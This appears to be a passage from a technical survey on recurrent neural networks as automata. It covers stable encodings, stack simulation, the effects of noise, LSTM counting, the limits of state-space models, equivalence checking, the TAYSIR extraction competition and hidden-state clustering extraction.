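This last formula shows why H has to be large enough, since it leaves the value ½ unchanged and has slope H/4 there. If H is below 4, the slope is less than 1 and every value drifts towards ½. If H is above 4, values near ½ move away from it, towards a stable low or high level. With H = 3, the "even" and "odd" units start at 1 and 0 but reach 0.52 and 0.48 after ten 0s, and the network already wrongly rejects the string 001. With H = 6, they settle at about 0.93 and 0.07 and stay there however many 0s follow, and each step shrinks small errors. For the same reason, the one-unit tanh network for parity works with factors of 2 and −2, but its state fades with factors of 1 and −1.

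Some automata need a larger H, because the low units are not exactly zero. If a symbol leads from ten different states to the same state, that state's unit has ten inputs of weight H, and ten small values can add up to a false signal. Carrasco, Forcada and colleagues (2000), in *Stable Encoding of Finite-State Machines in Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Nets*, give a simpler proof that makes this explicit, for a similar construction without the weights of −H. They count a unit as low if its value is at most ε₀ and as high if it is at least ε₁, where ε₀ < ε₁. Let χ be the largest number of states from which one symbol leads to the same next state or the same output. The network follows the automaton if

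g(H(ε₁ − ½)) ≥ ε₁ and g(H(χε₀ − ½)) ≤ ε₀.

The first inequality ensures that one high input makes a unit high, and the second ensures that χ low inputs leave it low. So if the hidden state represents the right automaton state before the network reads a symbol, it also does afterwards, and by induction this holds for strings of every length. The smallest suitable H is just above 4 for χ = 1, 7.18 for χ = 2 and 11.47 for χ = 10.

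These are worst-case values, and typical automata work with smaller ones. Omlin and Giles built networks for random automata with 10, 100 and 1,000 states and tested them on strings of up to 1,000 symbols. All three networks classified every test string correctly once H was slightly above 6, although the theory guaranteed this for the 100-state automaton only at H = 13.8. When they redirected more transitions to a single state, the required H generally rose, as the theory predicts.

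An Elman network needs more units for the same job because it adds the contributions of the symbol and the old state instead of multiplying them. Carrasco, Forcada and colleagues use mn units, one for each pair of a state and the symbol that led to it. A bias of −3H/2 keeps a unit low unless both the right symbol and a suitable previous state are present. Korsky and Berwick use the same pairs in a ReLU network, where all values are exactly 0 or 1. These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

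### Storing a stack in one number

With unlimited precision, even bounded units can hold infinitely many states. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) used this to simulate Turing machines in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*. Their units apply a function that leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged and replaces smaller numbers with 0 and larger ones with 1.

The main idea is to store a whole stack of bits in the digits of one number q. An empty stack is q = 0, and the operations are:

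| Operation | Formula |
|---|---|
| push 0 | q/4 + 1/4 |
| push 1 | q/4 + 3/4 |
| read the top bit | 4q − 2, cut off at 0 and 1 |
| remove the top bit I | 4q − 2I − 1 |

Pushing 0 onto an empty stack gives 1/4, and then pushing 1 gives 13/16. To read the top bit, the network computes 4 · 13/16 − 2 = 1.25, which the activation function cuts to 1. Removing that bit gives 1/4 again. In base 4, a stored 0 appears as the digit 1 and a stored 1 as the digit 3. A stack with 0 on top therefore has a value between 1/4 and 1/2, and a stack with 1 on top has a value between 3/4 and 1. The gap between these ranges lets a continuous function read the top bit. Ordinary binary would leave no such gap, since numbers like 0.1000 and 0.0111 get closer together as the strings grow.

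A finite automaton with two stacks can simulate a Turing machine by using one stack for the tape on each side of the reading head. Siegelmann and Sontag estimate that 1,058 units are enough for a recurrent network to simulate a universal Turing machine, using rational weights and without multiplying units by one another. No algorithm can therefore decide in general whether a given unit in such a network ever takes the value 0. Equivalence between such a network and an automaton is also undecidable.

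Their network reads its whole input before doing most of its computation and may then run for any number of steps, whereas an ordinary recurrent network makes one update per symbol. Korsky and Berwick show that a network limited to one update per symbol can still implement a stack. Their ReLU network recognises balanced strings of any number of bracket types with six hidden units. Two units hold the stack, two detect a wrong closing bracket and two record that an error has occurred. The stack takes two units because an opening bracket has to divide the stored number and a closing bracket has to multiply it, but an Elman network uses the same recurrent weights for every symbol. The network therefore computes both results and uses a large negative input to set the wrong one to zero. A second-order network could use a different factor for each symbol.

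Korsky and Berwick then extend the result to all context-free languages, but this step is less convincing. It relabels the symbols as brackets, and a network that reads the original symbols would have to infer those labels. For palindromes, for example, it would have to locate the middle.

These stacks run out of precision quickly. Weiss and colleagues calculate that a 32-bit number can hold only about 15 pushes of a similar kind. *A provably stable neural network Turing Machine* (2020) instead gives the network a separate stack whose memory grows with the stack's depth, and proves that the network can follow a stack automaton on arbitrarily long strings.

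### What noise takes away

A network that stores information in ever finer digits is vulnerable to noise. In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen proved in 1997 that with any amount of noise, such networks can recognize only regular languages. In their model, a random disturbance moves the hidden state after every step, and the network must give the right answer with probability above 1/2 by some fixed margin. The hidden states must lie in a bounded region, and the noise must have a reasonably smooth probability density. Noise blurs nearby hidden states together, so the network can reliably tell apart only finitely many states in a bounded region.

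Maass and Orponen also proved that for every regular language over two symbols, some network recognises it without error as long as no disturbance exceeds a certain size. This result is consistent with the Omlin–Giles construction, in which each step corrects small errors left by the previous one.

Gaussian noise is more damaging, because it can occasionally move a hidden state by any distance. In *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, Maass and Sontag proved that a network with such noise can recognise a language only if, for some fixed r, the last r symbols of a string decide whether it belongs to the language, with at most finitely many short strings as exceptions. Such a network can recognise the strings that end with 0, but it cannot recognise those that begin with 0 or compute parity, which depends on every symbol.

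The proof shows that the noise gradually erases information about earlier symbols. At each step, with some fixed probability c > 0, the next hidden state is drawn from one fixed distribution, regardless of the current hidden state and the next symbol. So if the network reads the same r symbols from two different hidden states, its acceptance probabilities differ by at most (1 − c)^r. If c is 1% and the network has to be right 90% of the time, it must accept strings in the language with probability at least 0.9 and all others with probability at most 0.1, a gap of at least 0.8. Since 0.99^23 is less than 0.8, two strings with the same last 23 symbols must get the same answer.

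With small noise, this limit may have no practical effect. A Gaussian disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.01 has a probability below 10^(−500) of exceeding 0.5, so a network whose states are far enough apart could follow an automaton on every string it will ever read. The theorems are mainly useful for comparing designs, because tiny disturbances destroy a deep stack stored in one number but not well-separated automaton states.

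### Why LSTMs can count and GRUs cannot

LSTMs and GRUs are often regarded as near equivalents, but they differ in whether their values can grow. Each entry of an LSTM's second vector, the memory cell, follows the update

new c = f · c + i · u,

where the gates f and i lie between 0 and 1 and the proposed change u lies between −1 and 1. If both gates are 1 and u is 1 or −1, the cell goes up or down by one. A GRU uses a single gate z in

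new h = z · h + (1 − z) · u,

which is a weighted average of the old value and a number between −1 and 1. It can keep the old value or replace it, but it cannot keep all of it and add 1, so h never leaves the range from −1 to 1. The tanh function confines an Elman network to the same range. An Elman network with ReLU can count by using one unit for increases and another for decreases, and comparing the two.

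Weiss and colleagues conclude that LSTMs and ReLU networks are at least as powerful as a simple counter machine, which is a finite automaton with counters that it can raise, lower, reset and compare with zero. One counter is enough to recognise strings of n a's followed by n b's, which no finite automaton can do. *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata* (2020) adds that an idealised LSTM can also compare a counter with numbers other than zero, such as 5.

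Saturation, an idealisation from Merrill's *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019), is the limit in which all weights grow without bound, so that each gate becomes 0 or 1 and tanh becomes a step function. In this limit, each unit of an Elman network or GRU takes only a few values, so these networks are finite automata. LSTM cells can still count, so LSTMs are not limited to finitely many states. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) reports that LSTMs trained on natural language partly approach this limit, with gate values clustered around discrete levels.

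A standard LSTM with finite weights cannot count forever in exact arithmetic. Its forget gate f is always below 1, so the cell loses part of its count at every step. If the gate's input is 10, then f is about 0.99995. A cell that adds 1 at each step then levels off near 22,000, and its count is already off by one half after about 150 steps. In 32-bit arithmetic, the gate rounds to exactly 1 once its input exceeds about 17, and this loss disappears. Rounding therefore makes counting more accurate here, although it also limits every network to finitely many states in principle.

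Weiss and colleagues saw similar drift in trained networks. They trained an LSTM and a GRU, each with ten units, on strings of n a's followed by n b's, with n up to 100. The LSTM used particular cells as counters and worked up to n = 256, beyond which it failed because small errors had added up. The GRU was already accepting strings with one b too many at n = 39.

Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020), in *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures*, classify saturated networks by how much memory they use and by whether a weighted automaton can describe their update. A finite automaton needs a fixed number of bits, whereas a counter that has reached n needs about log₂ n. They prove that a weighted automaton cannot describe the LSTM's update, although it can describe that of the quasi-recurrent network (QRNN), whose gates depend on the input but not on the hidden state. An LSTM can use its current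 count to decide what to do next, which a linear update cannot. Merrill and colleagues only conjecture that the hierarchy extends to networks with finite weights, though their experiments support it.

A GRU is limited to finitely many states only if its precision is finite. Korsky and Berwick prove that with infinite precision, infinitely large weights and a nonlinear output function, GRUs are at least as powerful as automata with a stack.

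### Linear recurrent layers and state-space models

State-space models such as Mamba use layers whose update is linear in the hidden state, hₜ = hₜ₋₁A(xₜ) + b(xₜ), and apply nonlinear functions only between layers. The matrices A(x) that the design allows mainly determine which automata these models can simulate.

Mamba's matrices are diagonal with positive factors, so a unit cannot track parity by flipping its sign at each 1. Adding layers does not help. If a Mamba unit reads the same symbol repeatedly, its value can only rise or only fall, and at finite precision it must eventually stop changing. The next layer then receives a constant input, so its units eventually stop changing too. But the parity of a string of 1s changes with every added 1, so no fixed number of these layers can compute it.

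According to *Yggdrasil* (2026), Sarrof and colleagues found in 2024 that if precision is finite and no gate can be negative, a state-space model can recognise a language only if it is star-free, and that every star-free language is within reach of some such model. A regular language is star-free if repeating a string never makes the language's minimal automaton cycle through two or more states. For example, the strings that contain an *a* form a star-free language, but the strings with an odd number of 1s do not.

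A factor of −1 makes parity possible. For counting modulo 3 or more, *Bridging Expressivity and Scalability with Adaptive Unitary SSMs* (2025) notes that diagonal models need complex factors, which work like the rotating 2 × 2 blocks in Ebrahimi and Memisevic's networks. But even complex diagonal matrices give the same product in any order, which is a problem for tasks such as tracking five objects as they change places. That task takes a finite automaton with 120 states.

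Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) studied this task in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*. According to the summary of their result in *M²RNN* (2026), linear layers cannot solve it if their matrices are diagonal or the same for every input. The argument assumes a standard conjecture in complexity theory, that constant-depth threshold circuits cannot compose such permutations. They also found that one layer is enough if it has a full transition matrix that depends on the input, and such a layer learned the task in training.

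Full matrices require a lot of computation, so several designs use a form that requires less. DeltaNet's matrices have the form I − βvvᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, v is a column vector of length 1 and β is a number. This matrix multiplies the part of the hidden state along v by 1 − β and leaves the rest unchanged. β usually ranges from 0 to 1, which rules out negative eigenvalues. Allowing β = 2 and taking v = (1, −1)/√2 gives the matrix needed for parity, which swaps two entries.

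One swap per symbol is still restrictive, but any rearrangement of k objects can be made with at most k − 1 swaps. DeltaProduct, by Siems and colleagues, therefore applies several such matrices per symbol. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) credits Grazzi and colleagues (2025) with the general result that networks built from such products can learn any regular language.

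The eigenvalues of the individual matrices do not settle everything. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that a linear network can recognise some languages that are not star-free even if none of its matrices has a negative or complex eigenvalue. For example, let the matrix for a have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), as in the letter counter, and let the matrix for b have rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1). The only eigenvalue of each is 1, but their product has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 1). Starting from (1, 0), repeated reading of ab gives

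(0, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1), (1, −1), (1, 0),

and the cycle starts again. The network can therefore tell whether it has read ab an even or odd number of times, with no rounding at all. The same paper shows that rounding can also create cycles in DeltaNet-style networks that exact arithmetic would not produce. A limit on eigenvalues is therefore decisive for diagonal matrices but not for matrices in general.

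Newer designs aim at tasks where the order of inputs matters. In *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026), Mamba-3 still made errors tracking permutations of five objects under the main training conditions, despite its complex-valued updates. Adding an input-dependent reflection made such tracking possible within a single block. *Yggdrasil* instead stores a bank of transition matrices and uses the layer below to select one at each step. This design is close to a second-order network and can represent every finite automaton.

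## Can equivalence be checked from the network's outputs?

Comparing outputs string by string can show that a trained network and a proposed automaton differ, but proving them equivalent requires further knowledge about the network. For linear second-order networks, knowing the number of hidden units is enough, and a finite check can then decide equivalence. For networks with ReLU units, no algorithm can decide equivalence in every case, so researchers estimate how often the network and the automaton disagree.

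### A finite check for weighted automata

If two weighted automata with m and n states differ on any string, they differ on one of length at most m + n − 1. Kiefer (2020) proves this bound in *Notes on Equivalence and Minimization of Weighted Automata*, using a single automaton that computes the difference between the two. He traces the study of the equivalence problem to a 1961 paper by Schützenberger.

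This difference automaton has N = m + n states and runs the two automata side by side. Its initial vector is (α₁, −α₂), its final vector is β₁ stacked on β₂, and its matrix for each symbol σ is block diagonal with blocks M₁(σ) and M₂(σ). Its value on a string w is therefore f₁(w) − f₂(w), so the two automata are equivalent exactly when this value is 0 on every string.

Now let Fₖ be the set of all linear combinations of the configurations that the difference automaton reaches on strings of up to k symbols. Allowing one more symbol either adds at least one dimension to Fₖ or leaves it unchanged. Once it is unchanged, longer strings add nothing, because multiplying a vector in Fₖ by a transition matrix gives another vector in Fₖ. F₀ has at most one dimension and no Fₖ can have more than N, so the set stops growing by k = N − 1. If the automaton's value is 0 on every string of up to N − 1 symbols,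 the final vector gives 0 for every vector in the set. The set then contains the configurations reached on all strings, so the value is 0 on all strings.

For a two-state and a three-state automaton over the symbols a and b, the bound is 4, so the 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 strings of up to four symbols are enough to decide whether the two are equivalent. Leaving out even one string can give the wrong answer. For example, one three-state automaton starts at (0, 1, 2), ignores b, changes (x, y, z) to (y, z, 3y) at each a, and outputs the first entry. Its values on strings with zero to four a's are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 6, so it agrees with the two-state letter counter on all 31 strings except aaaa.

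Anyone who has the weights can check equivalence without running every string. Kiefer's algorithm keeps a list of configurations, beginning with the initial vector. It multiplies each one by every transition matrix and adds the result to the list only if it is not a linear combination of those already there. The list never has more than N entries, and the automata are equivalent if multiplying each entry by the final vector gives 0. The number of arithmetic operations is proportional to N³ times the number of symbols.

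This applies directly to linear second-order networks, whose hidden units are the states of a weighted automaton. Ebrahimi and Memisevic's network for parity has 256 units, so to compare its numerical outputs with those of a two-state automaton, we need strings of up to 257 symbols. There are more than 10^77 such strings, but the algorithm examines at most 516 new configurations.

Equivalence is much harder to check from the outputs alone. For example, a weighted automaton with 21 states can output 1 on one particular string of twenty 0s and 1s, and 0 on all others. The automaton that always outputs 0 differs from it only on that string, so a tester who sees only outputs may have to try all 1,048,576 strings of length 20 to find the difference. The length bound makes the number of strings to test finite, but still impractically large.

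The check also requires exact equality, which trained networks almost never reach. If a network outputs 0.999 where the automaton outputs 1, the algorithm correctly reports a difference, even if both would accept the string. Comparing accept/reject decisions instead of numbers is harder. A classical result shows that no algorithm can decide, for every probabilistic automaton, whether any string gets a value above a given threshold.

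Equivalence is also decidable for some other machines with infinitely many states. *Equivalence of Deterministic Weighted Real-time One-Counter Automata* (2024) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for deterministic automata that have one counter and read a symbol at every step. If two such automata differ, the algorithm returns a shortest string on which they differ. These automata count in a way that resembles LSTMs, but the algorithm compares two automata and cannot take a trained LSTM as input.

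### Why no algorithm works for every ReLU network

Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, proved that no algorithm can decide for every pair of recurrent language models whether they give all strings the same probability. The result holds for Elman networks with one layer of ReLU units, a softmax output, rational weights and unlimited precision. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, extended it to comparisons between a network and a probabilistic or weighted automaton.

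Both proofs use the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given Turing machine ever stops on a given input. No algorithm can do this for every machine. The proofs turn each machine into a network so that an algorithm for checking equivalence would also solve the halting problem.

The automaton in Marzouk and de la Higuera's proof has a single state and a single letter, a. At each step it gives probability 1/2 to another a and 1/2 to the end of the string. The network simulates the Turing machine with stacks stored in the digits of its hidden units' values, following Siegelmann and Sontag. It carries out one step of the machine for each a it reads and uses the letters for nothing else. One hidden unit stays at 0 until the machine halts and then becomes 1.

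This halting unit feeds the output for a. As long as the unit is 0, the outputs for a and for the end of the string are equal, so softmax gives each a probability of 1/2, as the automaton does. If the machine halts, the output for a rises by 1 and its probability changes to 2/3, because Marzouk and de la Higuera's softmax uses powers of 2. The network and the automaton are therefore equivalent exactly when the machine never halts.

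It follows that no algorithm can compute a distance between networks and automata in general, because any distance is 0 exactly when the two are equivalent, so computing it would decide equivalence. Chen and colleagues use the same argument to show that no algorithm can find the smallest number of hidden units that reproduces a given network. If the machine never halts, the network always gives each option probability 1/2, which requires no hidden units.

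A limit on string length makes the problem decidable, since one can try every string. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that it is still EXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. However, they measure difficulty by the number of digits in the length limit, and their proof uses only one letter, so there are only m + 1 strings of up to m symbols. The difficulty comes from very large limits, such as a billion, which takes only 30 binary digits to write. For a limit of a few thousand, one could simply run the network in their proof.

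Marzouk and de la Higuera show that when the probabilities of all finite strings add up to 1 under both the network and the automaton, an algorithm can also decide whether any string's two probabilities differ by more than a chosen amount c. The algorithm checks strings one by one until those it has seen carry at least 1 − c of the total probability under both models. Every remaining string has a probability of at most c under both, so its two probabilities cannot differ by more than c.

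This is a weak kind of agreement. With c = 0.01, only strings with a probability above 1% under one of the models can reveal a difference, and each model has fewer than 100 of them. A network can also fail the condition on the sum. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the probability of ending the string shrinks so quickly that finite strings carry less than 15% of the total. Chen and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide for every ReLU network whether its probabilities add up to 1.

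With a length limit, this approximate comparison is NP-hard. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove this by starting from a logical formula with n true-or-false variables, whose values are set by a string of n bits. They construct a probabilistic automaton that gives such a string more probability the more clauses it satisfies, and a network that gives all strings of the same length the same probability. Finding the largest difference between their probabilities would determine whether some string satisfies the whole formula, which no known algorithm can do efficiently. The result also covers LSTMs, GRUs and networks with finite precision, because the network in the proof doesn't use its hidden state.

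For the same reason, the proof provides little information about recurrent networks in particular. The problem would be just as hard if a probabilistic automaton with one state replaced the network. The difficulty comes from the other automaton, which can be in several states at once, so the proof does not apply to comparisons with a deterministic automaton.

These results rule out a single method that works for every network, but they don't prevent a proof that a particular trained network is equivalent to a particular automaton. The networks in the undecidability proofs are also unlike anything training is likely to produce. Marzouk and de la Higuera leave open whether equivalence is also undecidable for networks with sigmoid or tanh units. With finite precision, equivalence is decidable for all of these networks, but they usually have far too many states to check.

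### What random tests can prove

Random testing works for any network, because it requires only outputs. We choose a probability distribution over strings, draw n strings independently and compare the network's decisions with the automaton's. If the two disagree with probability at least ε on a random string, the chance that they agree on all n is at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn).

If a network and an automaton disagree on at least a fraction ε of strings from some distribution, the probability that they agree on all n strings drawn independently from it is at most (1 − ε)^n. This is at most δ if n ≥ (1/ε) ln(1/δ). For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about 300 strings are enough. If the network and the automaton agree on all of them, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than 1% of strings from this distribution. The number of strings needed doesn't depend on the number of hidden units, the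 type of network or the size of the automaton.

The calculation assumes a single test of an automaton chosen in advance. Extraction methods usually propose a series of automata, using each counterexample to build the next, so there are many chances for a bad automaton to pass. If twenty successive automata each disagree with the network on 1% of strings, and each is tested on a new sample of 300, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%.

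The usual correction goes back to Dana Angluin's 1987 work on learning automata from queries. It allows a failure probability of δ/2ⁱ for the i-th automaton, so that all the failure probabilities together add up to at most δ. The i-th test then needs

nᵢ = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

strings. With the same ε and δ as before, this is about 370 strings for the first automaton, 990 for the tenth and 7,200 for the hundredth. The guarantee therefore remains affordable even for long series.

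Guarantees of this kind are called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Yovine and Visca) uses them to check whether a network has a required property without first extracting an automaton for the whole network. The method learns an automaton for the strings on which the network violates the property. If this automaton accepts no strings, violations are probably rare under the chosen distribution. If it accepts some, the method has found a real violation, and the automaton describes which other strings are likely to be violations.

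The choice of distribution can make a test on random strings meaningless. Take the language 1*, which contains the binary strings without any 0s. Only one of the 1,048,576 strings of length 20 belongs to it, so an automaton that rejects everything is right on more than 99.9999% of them. It would pass a test with 300 strings drawn uniformly from this set 99.97% of the time. A tester would need to draw about 3.1 million strings to have a 95% chance of including the one it gets wrong.

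Testing a few short strings would have worked much better here, because the automaton that rejects everything is already wrong on the empty string. Another remedy is to draw half the test strings from the language and half from outside it, much as Cleeremans and colleagues tested grammatical strings separately, but this requires knowing the language in advance. A network trained on 1* may also accept a few unintended strings, and those will be as hard to find as the single string was.

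### Tests based on the proposed automaton

Software engineers use conformance testing for the similar problem of checking whether a program follows its specification. It uses the states of the proposed automaton to choose test strings, rather than drawing them at random. *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (Muškardin, 2024) describes the best-known version, the W-method, which Chow introduced in 1978.

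Each test string in the W-method has three parts. The beginning leads to some state of the automaton and then takes one of its transitions. The middle is any string of up to m − n symbols, including the empty string, where n is the number of states in the automaton and m is the assumed maximum number in the tested system. The end comes from W, a fixed set of strings that can tell any two states of the automaton apart. If the system has at most m states and passes all the tests, it is equivalent to the automaton.

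For parity, the strings ε (the empty string) and 1 lead to the two states, and the set W needs only ε, because one state accepts and the other rejects. If the network has at most two states, the five strings ε, 0, 1, 10 and 11 prove that it computes parity. But each additional state that we allow roughly doubles the number of tests:

| Largest number of states the network may have | Strings to test |
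|---|---|
| 2 | 5 |
| 12 | 6,143 |
| 32 | about 6.4 billion |

The guarantee is therefore of little use for trained networks, because we usually have no proof that they use only a few of their possible states. Muškardin points out that this assumption is also risky for ordinary software, because a program written to have ten states may have more if it contains bugs. Similarly, a network that has generalised wrongly can need extra states to account for its mistakes.

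In practice, testers keep the structure of the W-method but choose the middle part at random. One version that Muškardin describes visits every state of the automaton equally often, then adds a random string followed by a random member of W. This reaches states that uniformly random strings almost never reach. Other methods use the network's hidden states to guide the search for counterexamples.

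In 2022, Muškardin and co-workers ran tests of this kind on networks trained on regular languages and found counterexamples to automata that other extraction methods had accepted. The network was often wrong about these strings, because it had not learned the intended language perfectly. A failed test alone therefore does not show whether the extraction or the training went wrong, but comparing the network's answer with the intended language does.

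Stronger tests can also find errors in an automaton that looks perfect. In *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) extracted an eight-state automaton that matched one network on every string of a hidden test set, but when they used stronger tests they obtained a ten-state automaton for the same network. For another network, an 18-state automaton was wrong on only 0.002% of the test strings, but stronger tests found many counterexamples and the automaton grew substantially. They suspect that this network was trained on a regular language and failed to generalise to all strings. Both smaller automata would summarise their networks well on typical strings, but neither is equivalent to its network.

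### Measures for numerical outputs

When the outputs are probabilities, the network and the automaton will nearly always differ a little, and the choice of measure determines which differences count. Suppose that after some prefix, the network gives probability 0.50 to a, 0.45 to b and 0.05 to the end of the string. Automaton P gives 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, while automaton Q gives 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. Five common measures rate them as follows:

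| Measure | Automaton P | Automaton Q |
|---|---|---|
| Largest difference | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Mean squared error | 0.0017 | 0.104 |
| Divergence | 0.005 | 0.62 |
| Word error | 1 | 0 |
| Ranking score (1 is best) | 0.98 | 1 |

Of these measures, only the largest difference can support a claim about every string, and only if we take the maximum over all prefixes. Testing a sample gives a lower bound on that maximum, because an untested prefix may have a larger difference. The other measures are usually averages over a test set.

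The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p ln(p/q) over all options, where p is the network's probability and q is the automaton's. It is infinite if the automaton gives probability 0 to an option to which the network gives a positive probability. Softmax never outputs exactly 0, as Chen and colleagues note, so the divergence is infinite whenever the automaton gives any option probability 0. For example, the probabilistic parity automaton never ends a string in the state "even", so the divergence is infinite even if the network gives ending there a probability of only one in a million. Researchers who use this divergence therefore have to replace the automaton's zeros with small positive numbers.

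The word error rate is the share of positions at which the most probable symbol is wrong. It can be used to compare a model with real text, or an automaton with a network. It depends only on the top choice, so P's reversal of two nearly equal probabilities counts as an error, while Q has no errors.

The ranking score, normalised discounted cumulative gain, takes more of the order into account. It lists the symbols in the automaton's order, divides the network's probability for the symbol in position i by log₂(i + 1), and adds up the results. It then divides this total by the total for the network's own order. Automaton Q gets a perfect score because its order is right, although its probabilities are far off. Word error and ranking score are useful for judging predictions, but either can be perfect when the automaton's probabilities differ greatly from the network's.

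### The TAYSIR competition

The TAYSIR competition of 2023 compared extraction methods on a shared set of networks. Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues (2023, *TAYSIR Competition*) trained more than 10,000 networks and selected 11 that accept or reject strings and 10 language models. The task was to replace each network with a simpler model of any kind. More than 40 teams registered, and seven submitted over 700 models in total.

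Half of the competition score depended on how closely the new model reproduced the network's outputs on a hidden test set, and the other half on memory and computing time. Eyraud and colleagues provided a simple baseline for each track. For the networks that accept or reject strings, the baseline groups hidden states into clusters and treats each cluster as a state of a finite automaton. Eyraud and colleagues left out networks for which the baselines already worked almost perfectly, so extraction looked harder in the competition than it would on a random selection of networks.

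Muškardin and colleagues won overall, using automata learning with tests based on the proposed automaton. These were the results on the networks that accept or reject strings:

| Task | Training data | Network | Winning team's error | Baseline's error | States in winning team's automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | regular language | Elman | 7.5% | 44.8% | 7,708 |
| 2 | regular language | Elman | 0 | 50.0% | 8 |
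| 3 | regular language | GRU | 0 | 50.0% | 9 |
| 4 | regular language | GRU | 0 | 50.0% | 5 |
| 5 | regular language | GRU | 0 | 52.1% | 5 |
| 6 | regular language | LSTM | 0.002% | 49.8% | 18 |
| 7 | regular language | transformer | 0 | not listed | 2 |
| 8 | proteins | GRU | 32.7% | 32.7% | not stated |
| 9 | context-free grammar | Elman | 0.7% | 92.7% | not stated |
| 10 | context-free grammar | GRU | 1.5% | 6.8% | not stated |
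| 11 | proteins | LSTM | 0.8% | 71.0% | not stated |

On tasks 2 to 7, very small automata reproduced the networks almost perfectly. The GRU in task 3 has two layers of 512 units, but an automaton with nine states gave the same answer on every test string. The baseline was wrong about half the time on most of these tasks. Someone who had only the baseline might have concluded that these networks do not behave like finite automata, so a failed extraction is weak evidence that no small automaton matches the network.

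Task 1 shows this even more clearly. The winning automaton has 7,708 states and was wrong on 7.5% of the test strings, while a 200-state version was wrong on 12%. The network had learned a regular language with 99.8% accuracy, although Muškardin and colleagues suggest that it may behave like a context-free language. If Eyraud and colleagues used similar strings to test the network and the extracted models, the automaton for that regular language would have disagreed with the network on only about 0.2% of them. The learning algorithm therefore probably missed a much better automaton.

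The same automaton agreed with the network on all 10,000 validation strings available to the teams. Muškardin and colleagues had already used these strings to look for counterexamples during learning, so the agreement proved very little. An independent test requires strings that played no part in building the automaton. If the automaton had agreed with the network on 10,000 such strings, chosen at random, the sampling bound would have put the disagreement below 0.03% with 95% confidence.

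The error rates on tasks 8 to 11 need to be compared with those of a model that always gives the same answer. On task 9, the error rates of the baseline and the team ranked second on that task add up to exactly 100%, as they would if one accepted every string and the other rejected them all. If so, the better constant answer would be wrong on 7.3% of strings. By the same reasoning, it would be wrong on 6.8% in task 10 and 29% in task 11. The winning automata did much better on all three tasks, although the networks do not seem to be finite automata of a manageable size.

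On Task 8, by contrast, the baseline and two of the teams had identical error rates, again as if they had given constant answers, and the most accurate of the three leading teams was better by about one string. Muškardin and colleagues found no meaningful structure in this network, and larger automata did not reduce the error. The network classified only 73% of proteins correctly. The result could mean that no small automaton closely approximates the network, or that the available methods could not find one.

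Garat, Iturbide and colleagues came second with a method based on PAC learning. Their error rates were higher than the winner's on the four tasks where the leading teams' accuracy differed most: 8.4% on task 1, 3.1% on task 9, 5.2% on task 10 and 2.2% on task 11. This is consistent with an advantage for tests that use the automaton's structure, but the two teams also differed in other ways, such as how long they ran the learning.

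For the language models, the competition measured the mean squared error of the probabilities. Muškardin and colleagues divided the range of outputs into between 10 and 200 intervals and extracted automata in which each state outputs the average value of one interval. These automata had between 55 and 1,412 states and ranked first on nine of the ten tasks. Their mean squared errors were all below 0.0000002, or a typical error of less than 0.0005.

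Such a small error can be misleading when the outputs are probabilities of whole strings, because these are often tiny too. If every test string has a probability below 0.0001, a model that always outputs 0 has a mean squared error below 0.00000001. Comparisons with the baseline, a weighted automaton built by spectral learning, are more informative. On one protein task, the winner's error was 0 to seven decimal places after Eyraud and colleagues scaled it up, compared with 0.14 for the baseline. On the only transformer among the language models, the winner's error was just 28% lower than the baseline's, even with 1,412 states.

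## How is a finite automaton extracted from a trained network?

Every extraction method groups prefixes into automaton states. The oldest methods group prefixes whose hidden states lie close together, on the assumption that the network will process later input the same way after each of them. Other methods compare the network's outputs on longer strings, and some use both hidden states and outputs.

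### Dividing the hidden-state space into cells

The simplest method suits networks whose hidden units stay between 0 and 1. It cuts each unit's range into q equal parts, which divides the space of hidden states into cells, and then explores them:

1. Start with the cell that contains the initial hidden state, and keep that hidden state as the cell's representative.
2. From the representative, run the network for one step on each symbol and see which cell the new hidden state falls into.
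3. If the cell is new, make it a state of the automaton with the new hidden state as its representative. If it is not new, draw a transition to it and stop following that path.
4. When no new cells turn up, mark a state as accepting if the network accepts at its representative, and merge equivalent states with a standard minimisation algorithm.

Take the sigmoid parity network with weight strength H = 3, which wrongly rejects 001 because its values drift towards ½. With q = 2, each unit is either low or high, and the exploration takes four steps:

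| Representative (even, odd, output) | Symbol | New hidden state | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | (0.82, 0.18, 0.01) | the same |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | (0.01, 0.82, 0.82) | new |
| (0.01, 0.82, 0.82) | 0 | (0.19, 0.72, 0.71) | the same |
| (0.01, 0.82, 0.82) | 1 | (0.71, 0.02, 0.02) | the first |

The result is the two-state parity automaton, which is correct on every string, including 001. The method follows each transition only from a representative, so it never runs the network long enough for the drift to matter. The automaton therefore computes parity more accurately than the network does, so the two are not equivalent.

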